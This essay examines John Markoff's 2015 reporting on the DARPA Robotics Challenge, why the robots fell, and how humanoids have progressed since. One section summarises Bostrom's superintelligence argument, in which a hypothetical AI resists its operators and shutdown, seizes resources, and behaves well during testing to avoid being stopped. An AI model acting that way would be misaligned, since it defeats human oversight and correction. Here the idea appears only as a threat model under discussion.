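# John Markoff's 2015 reporting on the DARPA Robotics Challenge and the limits of robots

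## John Markoff, the robot contest and the AI warnings of 2014 and 2015

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest for disaster-response robots that ran from 2012 to 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, organised it and held trials in Florida in December 2013 and finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. John Markoff covered the contest for the New York Times, which published his article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* on 25 May 2015. He argued from the robots' slow progress that fears of a machine takeover, as voiced by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, were premature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the article does not name, had made the fullest case for such fears in a 2014 book.

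### Markoff's reporting up to 2011

Markoff came to robots late in a long career. He grew up in Palo Alto, took a master's degree in sociology and began writing about technology in 1977, according to the Shorenstein Center's *John Markoff*. He wrote first for Pacific News Service, a small San Francisco agency, covering surveillance, the microprocessor and the defence industry. He joined the New York Times in March 1988 and in 2013 shared a Pulitzer Prize for the paper's reporting on labour and automation.

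In an interview with the robotics news site Robohub, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), Markoff said he began covering robot contests in 2004, when DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles. AI and robotics became his main subject some years later. He had covered computer security for so long that he felt he was writing the same story again and again, and robots seemed to be making more progress.

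In July 2009 Markoff wrote The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, about a private meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The article introduced readers to two ideas that came back in 2014, the "intelligence explosion" and the singularity. In an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, smart machines design smarter machines, which design still smarter ones. The singularity is the computer scientist Vernor Vinge's name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. The headline was much more alarming than the meeting, where most of the researchers discounted the prospect of a centralised superintelligence and worried more about lost jobs, criminals with speech synthesisers and weapons that kill without a human decision. In the Robohub interview, Markoff later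 described himself as "really a messenger" in that case.

Markoff's interest in what robots could not do also predates the contest. The CCC Blog's *In Search of Robots More Like Us* (2011) summarises a feature he wrote four years before the Terminator article. The feature opened with the roboticist Rodney Brooks taking a quarter out of his pocket and twirling it in his fingers. Brooks argued that teaching a robot this trick is far harder than what IBM had just done with Watson, the program that won the quiz show "Jeopardy!".

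### A contest born of Fukushima

The contest grew out of DARPA's failed attempt to send robots whose development it had funded to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 wrecked it. Gill Pratt, the roboticist who ran the contest for DARPA, called the disaster "a great inspiration for us", as ScienceBlog reported in *Human-robot Teams Compete June 5 at DARPA Finals*. He wanted machines only for the first day or two of an emergency, when people cannot safely go in and communications are poor, and not for the long clean-up afterwards.

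DARPA designed much of the contest around bad communications. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, and a weak radio link can leave the operator blind in the middle of a movement. A semi-autonomous robot copes better because it can carry out a step, such as turning a door handle, by itself once the operator has chosen it. DARPA therefore degraded the links on purpose. Pratt told reporters that half or more of the AI software ran on the operators' side, where it helped them picture the robot's surroundings. He was testing teams of people and machines, and he asked reporters to focus on how they worked together rather than on the hardware.

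DARPA also wanted to spare some teams the cost of building a robot. After a simulated round in June 2013, it lent the best teams Atlas, a humanoid robot with two arms and two legs made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. DARPA (2013) counted seven of these teams, but Markoff counted six in his article on the unveiling. According to DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts*, Atlas stood 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 330 pounds, and at its debut a cable connected it to an outside power supply and to the computer a person used to command it.

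Markoff's account of that debut, The New York Times' *Modest Debut of Atlas May Foreshadow Age of ‘Robo Sapiens’* (2013), is the most hopeful of his pieces on the contest. He wrote that computers were "beginning to grow legs" and quoted Gary Bradski, a Silicon Valley AI specialist, on the arrival of a new species. He also cited people who expected humanoid robots to guide shoppers and help the elderly "sooner rather than later". But he also noted that both robots on show were tethered in case they fell. Pratt compared Atlas to a one-year-old child, who can barely walk and often topples over, though he expected it to reach something like the level of a two-year-old soon.

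### The Florida trials of December 2013

Sixteen teams took their robots to the Homestead-Miami Speedway on 20 and 21 December 2013. The eight tasks were to drive a utility vehicle, cross rough ground, climb a ladder, clear debris, pass through doors, cut through a wall, close valves and attach a hose. Each was worth up to four points, for a maximum of 32.

Markoff's first report, *By Sci-Fi Standards, Newest Robots May Disappoint* (The New York Times, 2013), opens with a robot pulling a door by its handle, then losing its grip and letting the door slam shut. The robot belonged to Team Schaft, a group of former Tokyo University roboticists whose company Google had just bought. Schaft was one of the favourites, and many rivals were doing worse. Some struggled to press the accelerator of a vehicle like a golf cart, and many did not attempt all eight tasks. Markoff concluded that humanoid robots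 would remain "more science fiction than science fact for a while longer".

In the same report, Markoff also noted that DARPA's first driverless race ended in failure in 2004, but that several vehicles finished a long desert course on their own a year and a half later. By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on California freeways, which Markoff had been the first to report. He wrote that self-driving cars had progressed much faster than predicted, and that it was unclear how quickly the walking robots would follow.

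The report also makes clear that the robots were semi-autonomous. On the debris field, Schaft's operator picked the spots for the robot's feet, and the robot then took the steps and kept its balance.

By the end of the weekend the mood had changed. In The New York Times' *Japanese Team Dominates Competition to Create Generation of Rescue Robots* (2013), Markoff described Schaft's performance as almost flawless. The team scored 27 points and missed five because wind blew a door out of the robot's grasp and the robot could not climb out of the vehicle after driving it. Markoff wrote that the machines moved "in slow motion", but he found general agreement that the event was a watershed, perhaps comparable to the Homebrew Computer Club, the hobbyist group from which the personal computer industry grew. Marc Raibert of Boston Dynamics was a little less enthusiastic about its importance, though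 he called it "a Woodstock for robots".

The scores support both reports. Schaft was far ahead of a weak field, so a reporter could fairly write about the best robot or the typical one. Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, later reported in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) that three of the sixteen teams scored nothing, only four earned any points for driving, and only three earned more than half of the available points. When Markoff cited the same trials as evidence in May 2015, he wrote about the slowness and no longer mentioned a watershed.

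### Harder rules for the finals

Six months after the trials, DARPA (2014) announced that it would "raise the bar". The table lists the conditions of the trials alongside those DARPA planned for the finals, based on that announcement and Keay's comparison.

| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Half an hour per task, four hours in all | About one hour for the whole course |
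| Order of tasks | Separate, with a chance to reset the robot in between | One after another |
| Power | Cable from outside | Batteries on board |
| Falls | Safety tether | No tether; the robot must get up unaided |
| Link to operators | Wired, with varying data speed | Wireless, slower and with frequent gaps |

Accounts of the 2013 trials differ on the last row. Keay wrote that robots and operators were in constant communication, while Markoff reported from the speedway that DARPA varied the bandwidth to penalise teams that steered their robots by hand. DARPA promised in its announcement to degrade communications "further" at the finals, which supports Markoff's account. The link in Florida was probably never cut, but its quality varied.

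The tasks changed less than the conditions. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' official account, lists the tasks as driving, getting out of the vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall, a surprise task, crossing or clearing rubble, and climbing stairs. The surprise task was new. At the trials DARPA had specified everything down to the smallest detail, so teams could rehearse each movement in their laboratories, and a task that nobody knew beforehand took away part of that advantage.

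The winner would receive $2 million, the runner-up $1 million and the third team $500,000. DARPA (2015) counted 25 qualified teams, 14 of them new. Schaft, which had won the trials, had withdrawn to work on its first commercial product. Anyone who compares the two events to measure progress therefore has to allow for the harder conditions, the many newcomers and Schaft's absence.

Pratt told reporters that a substantial fraction of the robots would have difficulty on the course, and added, "We do that on purpose." He hoped that some of the best teams would manage most or all of the tasks. DARPA had set the course near the limit of what the best robots could do, so it expected many failures. Those failures show the robots' limits in 2015, but they are a poor guide to how quickly robots were improving.

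### What Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Gates feared

Bostrom, who then taught at Oxford, published "Superintelligence" in the summer of 2014. He used the word to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. He argued that once a machine is about as good as people at designing AI, it can help improve its own design, and the improved version can do the same again. This is the process Good called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom argued that nothing in it guarantees that the resulting machine will care about people, because a system can combine great intelligence with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

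Such a goal is dangerous because a system will usually achieve more of any goal by staying switched on, keeping that goal unchanged and gathering resources. A sufficiently capable paperclip maker would therefore have reason to resist its operators and take over materials that people need, even if it bore them no ill will. It might also behave well while its operators could still stop it, so good behaviour in testing would be weak evidence that it was safe. Bostrom concluded that people must work out how to control such a machine before they build it.

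Much of this is open to dispute. Bostrom thought a fast rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence was more likely than a slow one, but he had no example of such a rise, and a slow one would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. He was also more cautious about dates than his popular reputation suggests. The expert surveys he cited gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040, and he thought later dates deserved more weight than the experts had given them. That timetable is consistent with robots being unable to open a door in 2015.

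The three famous warnings were much shorter. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was close to Good's: a machine could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Musk, speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon. He did not explain there how AI would threaten humanity's survival, though he had recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers that August. Gates, the most measured of the three, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015 that he expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought could be good if people managed it well. He expected superintelligence to become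 a concern a few decades later, and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

Markoff summed up all three as alarm over "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". That phrase is his own, and none of the remarks he quoted from the three men mentions self-awareness. It fits the films he opened with, "Ex Machina" and "Chappie", and the killer robot of "The Terminator" in his headline. He had some excuse, since Musk's demon hardly suggests software with a badly chosen goal. In the Robohub interview, Markoff also argued that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had partly brought the Terminator comparisons on itself by talking of existential risks.

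Still, the film image and Bostrom's argument describe different dangers, so different evidence counts against each. The Terminator is conscious and hostile, and it has a body that can chase people through doors. A robot that falls over on a doorstep is good evidence that nobody could build one in 2015. Bostrom's machine need not be conscious or hostile, and it could act through computer networks, money and the people it persuades, but it would have to be very good at planning and reasoning. In the May article, Pratt divided AI into perception (recognising images and speech), where he saw extraordinary progress, and cognition (the planning and reasoning behind true autonomy), where he saw very little. His judgement about cognition bears on Bostrom's argument much more directly than the falls do.

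## What "Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away" argued

The New York Times put the article online on 25 May 2015, eleven days before the finals in Pomona, and printed it the next day on page D2 under the headline "A Reality Check for A.I." Markoff therefore had not yet seen the falls that made the contest famous. He worked from the 2013 trials in Florida and from interviews with the roboticists about their preparations.

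### From the films to the robots

Markoff began with films in which robots move with great and often malicious dexterity, and with the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates. He replied, "Not so fast," and said the DARPA Robotics Challenge would provide what engineers call the "ground truth", a reality check on the state of the art in mobile robotics.

Markoff judged from the interviews that the teams "appear to have made limited progress" in the year and a half since Florida. The robots in Florida had been so slow that reporters compared the event to watching paint dry. At Pomona they would have an hour for eight tasks that would probably take a person less than ten minutes, and Markoff expected them to fail at many. People would still have to help them into the driver's seat. None would be autonomous, and even the semi-autonomous ones would be "largely helpless without human supervisors".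 Markoff concluded that nobody needed to worry about a Terminator "creating havoc anytime soon".

The prediction about the contest was sound, and the falls in June confirmed it. The inference from the contest to the future is weak. The gap between an hour and ten minutes shows how far the robots were behind people in 2015, but a forecast also depends on how fast they were catching up. Markoff gave only his impression of "limited progress" on that point, without times or success rates from the teams' laboratories. He also put no date on "anytime soon", so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

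### Perception without cognition

Markoff explained the robots' weakness mainly through Pratt's distinction between perception, which had improved greatly in the previous five years, and cognition, which had barely improved. On this view, a robot might recognise a door handle but be unable to work out what to do when the door jams, so a person has to decide for it. "Without the person, these machines could hardly do anything at all," Pratt said.

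This division leaves out much of what makes a rescue robot fail. A robot can detect a step correctly, plan the right movement and still fall because its motors respond too slowly or its foot slips. Poor results in the contest are therefore weak evidence about robots' cognition, even if Pratt was right about it.

Pratt's expectations were also less reassuring than his quotations in the article. That summer, Pratt (2015) wrote in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* that two new technologies, cloud robotics and deep learning, could set off "a virtuous cycle of explosive growth". In cloud robotics, robots share what they learn through remote computers. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

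Pratt explained the title in an August interview, Defense One's *Here’s What The Military’s Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015). According to one leading theory, life diversified so quickly in the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago, because animals had developed eyes. Robots were now beginning to see too. The May article treats progress in perception as good news that highlights the lack of cognition, but Pratt thought it might start progress across the whole field. He could not tell when that would happen, though he expected it to be fast "because it will build on itself". He also thought that the use of such robots in real disasters was still "many, many years off". The two opinions are compatible, but the May article conveyed only something like the second.

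### Cheap robots and human partners

Markoff reported that roboticists around the world were rethinking their goals because machines that cannot plan need people to stay involved. He wrote that many had once hoped for complete autonomy but now thought about groups of people and robots working together.

Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, offered a counterintuitive rule: "The cheaper the robot, the more autonomy it has." iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner works alone, but it only wanders around a room. The company's more expensive Packbot, which helps to defuse bombs, needs a person to control it. Brooks (2010) had already given the reason in *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*. A Roomba that misses a spot can find it later, but military robots cost too much for their owners to risk a mistake. So the rule is at least partly about the price of errors, not just what machines can do. Brooks did not expect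 the rule to last, because he thought autonomy would start with cheap machines and "trickle up to the high end over time".

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the computing world to forget the singularity and think about "multiplicity". In his essay *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, which answers Hawking, Gates and Musk by name, he defines multiplicity as diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines to solve difficult problems. His main example is Google's search engine, which needs many different algorithms as well as the people who write web pages, link them and click on the results. He argues that the variety is itself useful, because a sufficiently diverse set of algorithms, each tuned to a different part of a problem, can sort things into categories better than any single one.

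Most of Goldberg's examples are software, such as Netflix's recommendations and Apple's Siri, so his case does not depend on robots being clumsy. His case is mainly about what researchers should pay attention to. Google's search engine needs people's clicks, but that is no reason to think every future system will, and someone could accept everything Goldberg wrote about multiplicity and still worry about the singularity.

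Markoff also called these human-robot groups "cloud robotics", which is a little misleading. In The New York Times' *The Robot in the Cloud* (2014), an interview that the online article links to, Goldberg used the term for robots that pool their learning, so that 10,000 robots could learn in an hour what would take one robot 10,000 hours. Goldberg's essay does describe people giving demonstrations and robots alerting them when confidence drops. But the method is attractive because it helps robots improve faster. Pratt listed it among the possible causes of explosive growth, while Markoff presented it as part of a retreat from autonomy.

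Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's self-driving car project, made the most general case for partnership. He told Markoff that technology progresses "by complementing people rather than replacing them". His own project fits this awkwardly, because the car it aimed to build would complement the passenger but replace the driver. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson, who worked at Google, wrote that the established car companies mostly wanted to assist a driver who stayed in control, while Google wanted a car whose rider would only have to say where to go.

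### What Markoff claimed and what he left open

Markoff explicitly claimed only that mobile robots were weak and depended on their operators, so the danger of a rampaging robot was not near. He never argued that software without a body cannot become dangerous, or that superintelligence is impossible. Goldberg had come closer to the second claim in the 2014 interview. Asked whether there was anything robots would never be able to do, he said he expected them to gain dexterity but not to "tell jokes, do research, or be creative", a prediction Markoff did not use.

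The layout of the article suggests a broader claim, though. Hawking's warning was about "full artificial intelligence", and "Not so fast" comes directly after it, so most readers will take the robots as an answer to Hawking. The print headline has the same effect, because it turns a reality check on mobile robotics into one on AI. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so this may not have been Markoff's choice. At the time, Robohub welcomed the article as "common sense" after a flurry of "fearmongering", and described the contest as the state of the art in AI technology. That description was wrong, because by Markoff's own account the most dramatic recent progress had come in vision and speech, which climbing stairs and turning valves test only indirectly.

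Pratt separated the two dangers more clearly in August, when Defense One asked about his biggest security concern. He answered that "the danger is not in the legs" but in the camera and the microphone, which people already carry in their phones. He was thinking of stolen data and malicious software, which are far more ordinary than superintelligence, and was not worried about a robot uprising. He had run a contest full of walking robots but did not think walking made a machine dangerous, whereas Markoff's reassurance depends almost entirely on how badly the robots moved.

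### The driverless cars of 2004 and 2005

The best counterexample to Markoff's forecast is in his own article. In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got past about seven of the 150 miles. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), a technical account of Stanford's car, gives the length as 142 miles and also reports that no vehicle covered more than 5 per cent of it. In October 2005 DARPA ran a second race on a new course. Five of the 23 starters finished, and Stanley won the $2 million prize in just under seven hours. The races were nineteen months apart, about as long as the robot teams had between Florida and Pomona, and a forecast based on the first would have been badly wrong about the second.

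Markoff based his prediction that 2015 would not be another 2005 partly on what the teams told him about how they had spent their time, and he was right. After the finals, The Economist also compared the robots with the driverless cars of ten years before. In a passage that Afflictor's *Humanoid Robots Are Not Yet At The Ready-For-Take-Off Point* quotes, it called the robots' progress "less spectacular" and judged that they had not reached the point the cars had reached by then.

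Thrun, who led the Stanford team, explained the difference to Markoff: "We had a relatively easy task. Today they're doing the hard stuff." Besides driving, a rescue robot had to walk around obstacles, remove debris, grasp things and use tools.

The technical account mostly supports him. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points along the course, with the corridor width and speed limits, so the car did not have to plan a route. It had to find the road surface, avoid obstacles and choose a safe speed. When one vehicle caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so the faster one could drive around it, which meant the car never had to deal with moving traffic. DARPA had also told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete the course, so Thrun and colleagues treated driving as "a software problem" and put their computers and sensors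 into a Volkswagen that already drove well. The humanoid teams' robots had experimental bodies as well as experimental software, and could fall over even when the software had selected a sensible action.

The desert race was harder in one respect, because the rules forbade any human help after the start, whereas the robots at Pomona had operators. Stanley also fits Brooks's rule poorly, since it was completely autonomous and carried six computers, five laser range finders, a camera and two radar sensors. The description "easy" is partly hindsight, since even in 2005, 18 of the 23 vehicles did not finish.

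Turning the breakthrough into something people could use then took a long time. In 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile contest that added moving traffic and some of the rules of the road. Six vehicles finished. Urmson dates the start of Google's programme to 2009. Of the roughly fifteen people on a Google team, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight with ties to the university, which regularly entered the DARPA races. By October 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles, but Thrun still thought deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010).

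Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, now runs driverless taxis in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A reporter who wrote in 2004 that robot taxis were far away would have been right, but would have missed the technology's most important advance, which came the following year.

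Humanoid robots have been slow to arrive as well. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa watched the same contest and reached the opposite conclusion from Markoff, writing in The Washington Post's *Welcome to the dawn of the age of robots* that a household robot like Rosie, the maid in the cartoon "The Jetsons", was "very close to reality". Markoff's forecast has proved more accurate. In December 2025 the founder of the Humanoids Summit, an industry meeting, told Fortune (2025) that many researchers expected humanoids to become the norm, but that "the question is really just how long it will take". Brooks remains wary of them. In a later article about his company Robust.AI, The New York Times reported that he would not go within three feet of one because he assumes it will lose its balance at some point.

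Thrun's answer does much to defend the forecast about walking robots. I would not apply it to AI in general, because the reason it works for robots supports the opposite conclusion for software.

Driverless cars improved so quickly after 2004 because the vehicle was ready and mainly the software was missing. A dangerous program of the kind Bostrom described could likewise act through computers and networks that already existed in 2015. A robot's trouble with doors and stairs is weak evidence about how soon anyone could write such a program.

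## What happened at Pomona and what it showed about robots

Twenty-three teams ran their robots at Pomona, and three completed all eight tasks. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), from Florida, took 50:26, and Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University, took 55:15. Krotkov and colleagues report that an unathletic person completed all the tasks in about two minutes in an informal test beforehand, so the winning robot was about twenty times slower.

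Among the other teams, four completed seven tasks and four completed none. In all, ten teams completed more than half of the tasks. DARPA counted only the better of each team's two runs, and together these runs earned 93 of a possible 184 points. Krotkov and colleagues warn that chance played a significant role with so few attempts. Scientific American reported that Tartan Rescue led after the first day, but KAIST and IHMC overtook it on the second.

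More teams scored on driving, the first task, than on any other. The fewest scored on cutting a hole in a wall, which many skipped. Robots that broke down early never reached the later tasks, so a low count doesn't prove a task was hard, but the organisers still thought the wall was among the hardest. In *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA’s Challenge*, Knight (2015) attributes such trouble to sensors that worked poorly in changing outdoor light and grippers that lacked the delicate touch of fingers.

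The surprise task also shows how much fine handling slowed the robots. Pulling down a lever on the first day took them an average of 5 minutes 36 seconds, while moving a plug from one socket to another on the second took 11 minutes 25 seconds. Norton, Ober and colleagues, who studied the human operators at the finals for the same volume as the official account, saw no robot try to pick up the plug again after dropping it.

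### Markoff's report and his later retelling

Markoff (2015) reported the results on 6 June in *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize*. He described robots that "collapsed through doorways, tumbled backward off short staircases" and fell over while reaching for a valve. On the Friday, seven and a half hours passed before any robot finished the course. He saw "clear progress" since the earlier contest in Florida, but judged that the robots were still "decades away" from the feats in "Ex Machina" and "Chappie".

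The results support Markoff's June wording better than the "limited progress" he had written of in May. Ten of 23 teams earned more than half the points at Pomona, where the conditions were harder, compared with only three of 16 in Florida. IHMC found that it had become about twice as fast at the tasks it could compare. "Decades away" can also be tested, unlike "anytime soon", because it would be wrong if a robot like those in the films appeared before 2035.

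Markoff wrote that the robots often stood motionless for minutes while they waited for their wireless connections to improve. That is only part of the explanation. Indoors, DARPA cut the main link for up to 30 seconds at a time between one-second bursts of data, but a slow second link stayed on throughout, and the blackouts stopped after about 45 minutes. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, of the IHMC team, published the times from their second run:

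| Task | Main radio link | Robot moving | Robot standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Full | 1:04 | None |
| Getting out of the vehicle | Full | 2:01 | 3:09 |
| Door | Full | 1:26 | 1:57 |
| Valve | Degraded | 2:13 | 3:29 |
| Wall | Degraded | 4:21 | 8:36 |
| Surprise task | Degraded | 2:59 | 5:29 |
| Rubble | Degraded | 2:08 | 4:49 |
| Stairs | Full | 1:37 | 5:08 |

IHMC's robot stood still for about 63 per cent of the time on the tasks with a full radio link and 66 per cent on those with a degraded one. So it was mostly waiting for its operators to study the scene, choose an action and convey it to the robot, and a perfect link would not have made it quick. These figures come from one run by one of the best teams, and the blackouts probably hurt weaker teams more.

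In July, Markoff (2015) retold the story less accurately in *The Next Wave*, for the online magazine Edge. He said 25 teams took part, but that is the number that qualified. He also said a person could do the tasks in about five minutes, which understates how far behind the robots were. He was right that only three robots completed the course and that the winner took about 45 minutes.

Markoff's most striking statement was that most of the robots "failed at the second task", the door. Officially the door was the third task, so a robot that never got through it could score at most two points. Sixteen of the 23 teams scored three or more, so at least that many got a robot through the door in at least one run. Norton and colleagues found that, among the teams they studied, robots that had to balance completed about 80 per cent of the steps in the door task, and the stable ones completed all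 of them.

Markoff may have been thinking of first attempts, since the official scores don't show a failure if the team succeeded on its other run. Knight also remembered the doors, and opened his article with robots foiled by a doorknob. But the error matters because Markoff used it to introduce a joke by Rodney Brooks, who had come to watch: "If you're worried about the Terminator, just keep your door closed." The results don't support the joke, at least for a lever-handled door that opened away from the robot, with people helping the robot from a garage. In the July version, Markoff also leaves out the "clear progress" of June and offers the contest as proof that expectations have outrun the technology.

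### Why the robots fell

Krotkov and colleagues counted 26 falls in the official runs, 14 on the first day and 12 on the second. Only Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, got up without help. Other teams had to send people to lift their robots and lost at least ten minutes each time.

The robot's shape mattered a great deal. Seven teams had robots that could take up a statically stable position, in which they would stay upright even if the power failed. KAIST's robot, for example, could kneel and roll on wheels. In the sample Norton and colleagues analysed, stable robots fell in 2.4 per cent of their attempts at moving around, compared with 10.3 per cent for the others, and never fell while handling objects. Two of the seven teams still scored nothing.

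In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues looked for the causes by asking the teams for reports and reviewing the videos. They had expected robots to be the main problem but came to blame the operators more. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people had to reposition the robot.

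IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day after such errors. On the rubble, the operator ordered a bad step. The team was overconfident after practising on much harder ground without a failure. Its software could warn of steps that were out of reach, but the warning was reliable only on flat ground. The operators had earlier disabled a feature that blocked such steps because they found it too cautious. On the stairs, the robot was visibly wobbling and the display showed that a foot was in the wrong place, but with time almost up, the team ordered the next step.

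Atkeson and colleagues add that a software bug contributed to the fall on the stairs. Their own team, WPI-CMU, and MIT also had bugs that extensive testing had missed. Behaviour that worked in the laboratory often failed after a small change. A slightly longer drill bit caused problems for KAIST. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell as it came off the rubble.

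No robot used the handrail on the stairs or put a hand on a wall to steady itself. A person does this without thinking, but each new point of contact changes the forces on a robot's whole body, which makes its movements harder to plan and control. IHMC also avoided it because the force sensors in its Atlas robot's wrists were faulty. No two-legged robot that fell got back up. Atlas was top-heavy, and its arms were too weak to lift it reliably.

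Even so, the hardware of 2015 did not make falls inevitable. Team WPI-CMU also used an Atlas, and scored 14 of 16 points over the two days without a fall or a reset. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a safeguard that helped. The software used the position and speed of the robot's centre of mass to estimate where its weight was heading, and corrected the estimate for outside forces, such as a door frame pressing against the robot. If the estimated point came too close to the edge of the area supported by the feet, the software stopped the current movement but kept the robot balancing. On the second day, a forearm failed during the wall task, and the drill jammed and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the movement in time for the operators to rescue the robot.

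There are reasons to be careful with this diagnosis. The teams' reports were voluntary, and a team may find it easier to admit an operator's slip than a poor design. Atkeson and colleagues also competed, using a deliberately slow strategy that their findings favor. Their team came seventh, and the six teams whose errors they stress are the six that beat it. They wrote partly to settle an argument with Tartan Rescue over whether CHIMP fell because it was hurrying. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, though rushing did lead operators to make mistakes. IHMC's detailed account of its own falls supports them on that point, but its engineers also warn that blame rarely belongs to the person or the machine alone.

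### Progress or a bust

Atkeson and colleagues complained that the public had learned only that robots "can't do much", are slow and fall down. They mainly blamed videos of the falls. DARPA's compilation had 140,000 views in its first month, and one by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million. Markoff's June report was fairer because it included the progress and explained that DARPA had removed the safety ropes.

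Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, defended the robots in Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015). He pointed out that few videos showed falls in 2013 because tethers had caught the robots, and that the finals needed much less remote control than the trials. He admitted that people still made all the high-level decisions, and thought even the slow permanent link was too generous for a real disaster.

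Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, compared the finals with what DARPA had announced in 2012. By his count, only one of the eight original tasks, opening a door and going in, had survived intact. Robots cut a small hole in plasterboard instead of breaking through a concrete wall, and moved a plug held in place by magnets instead of reconnecting a hose or cable. Four stairs replaced the ladder. DARPA had also dropped its requirement that fallen robots get up by themselves. Sofge wanted another contest in which every robot would have to fall.

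Sofge is right that DARPA lowered its demands, but an easier task is not always evidence that robots could not do the harder one. Robots had climbed a ladder in Florida, and Schaft's and KAIST's did it very well. Sofge's verdict and Templeton's are compatible, because Templeton compared the robots with those of 2013 and Sofge compared them with a promise. Templeton's comparison is more useful for a forecast, since it gives some idea of how fast robots were improving. Sofge himself noted that the first driverless race in 2004 had looked just as bad.

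How much the robots did for themselves is harder to judge. Pratt told Knight that they were "mostly just puppets". That description is too harsh about balance, which the Atlas robots' software handled without help, but fair about decisions. MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and let the robot plan the rest. The German team NimbRo had nine people controlling its robot for different tasks, including one who wore a virtual reality headset. Both teams completed seven tasks, NimbRo in 34 minutes and MIT in just over 50. The rules did not limit the number of operators, and teams could practise for most of the tasks, so direct control was often the sensible choice. The contest therefore shows how much autonomy the teams needed to score points, which may be less than they could have built.

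### Robot bodies in 2025 and 2026

Walking has improved most since then. At Pomona, most robots kept their weight over their feet at every moment, which made them slow. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners. The fastest robot, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and forty minutes, with people running beside it and several battery changes. Most of the other robots did not finish. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor steered itself round the course in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.

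One reason for the change is that developers now commonly train walking software by trial and error in simulation, varying the friction, the robot's weight and the pushes it receives. This training addresses the fragility that Atkeson and colleagues described. A half-marathon is still a narrow test, because a road has no rubble or door handles, and a robot that runs well may not be able to do useful work.

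Dexterity is a separate problem. In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", Brooks argued that companies were training robots on the wrong data. The companies mostly recorded how people's hands looked or moved, but not what they felt. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and Brooks cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. He expected the successful "humanoids" of the future to have wheels and specialised hands.

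Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. A good objection to it is that people can fold clothes by remote control with simple grippers, guided only by sight, so some skilled work does not need a sense of touch. But that does not show that robots can learn all handwork this way. The plug at Pomona is the kind of case Brooks has in mind, where the hand must detect a slip before it becomes visible.

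The jobs humanoids were doing by late 2025 avoided most of this difficulty. Agility Robotics reported that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Another company, Figure, reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, and that the forearm failed most often. The WPI-CMU team had the same trouble in 2015, when its Atlas robot's two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The container and part counts are the companies' own figures, but they describe real work that no robot at Pomona could have kept up for a day.

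Both jobs consist of one repeated movement in a place that people have arranged for it, so they are weak tests of autonomy in unfamiliar surroundings. Homes are a better test. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it still planned to have people teleoperate the robot through chores it did not know.

Markoff's forecast of "decades away" has held up so far for robots that can enter an unfamiliar building on foot and do what a person could do there. It would have been a poor forecast for running, because robots beat the human record eleven years after they were falling on four stairs.

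## From clumsy robots to doubts about superintelligence

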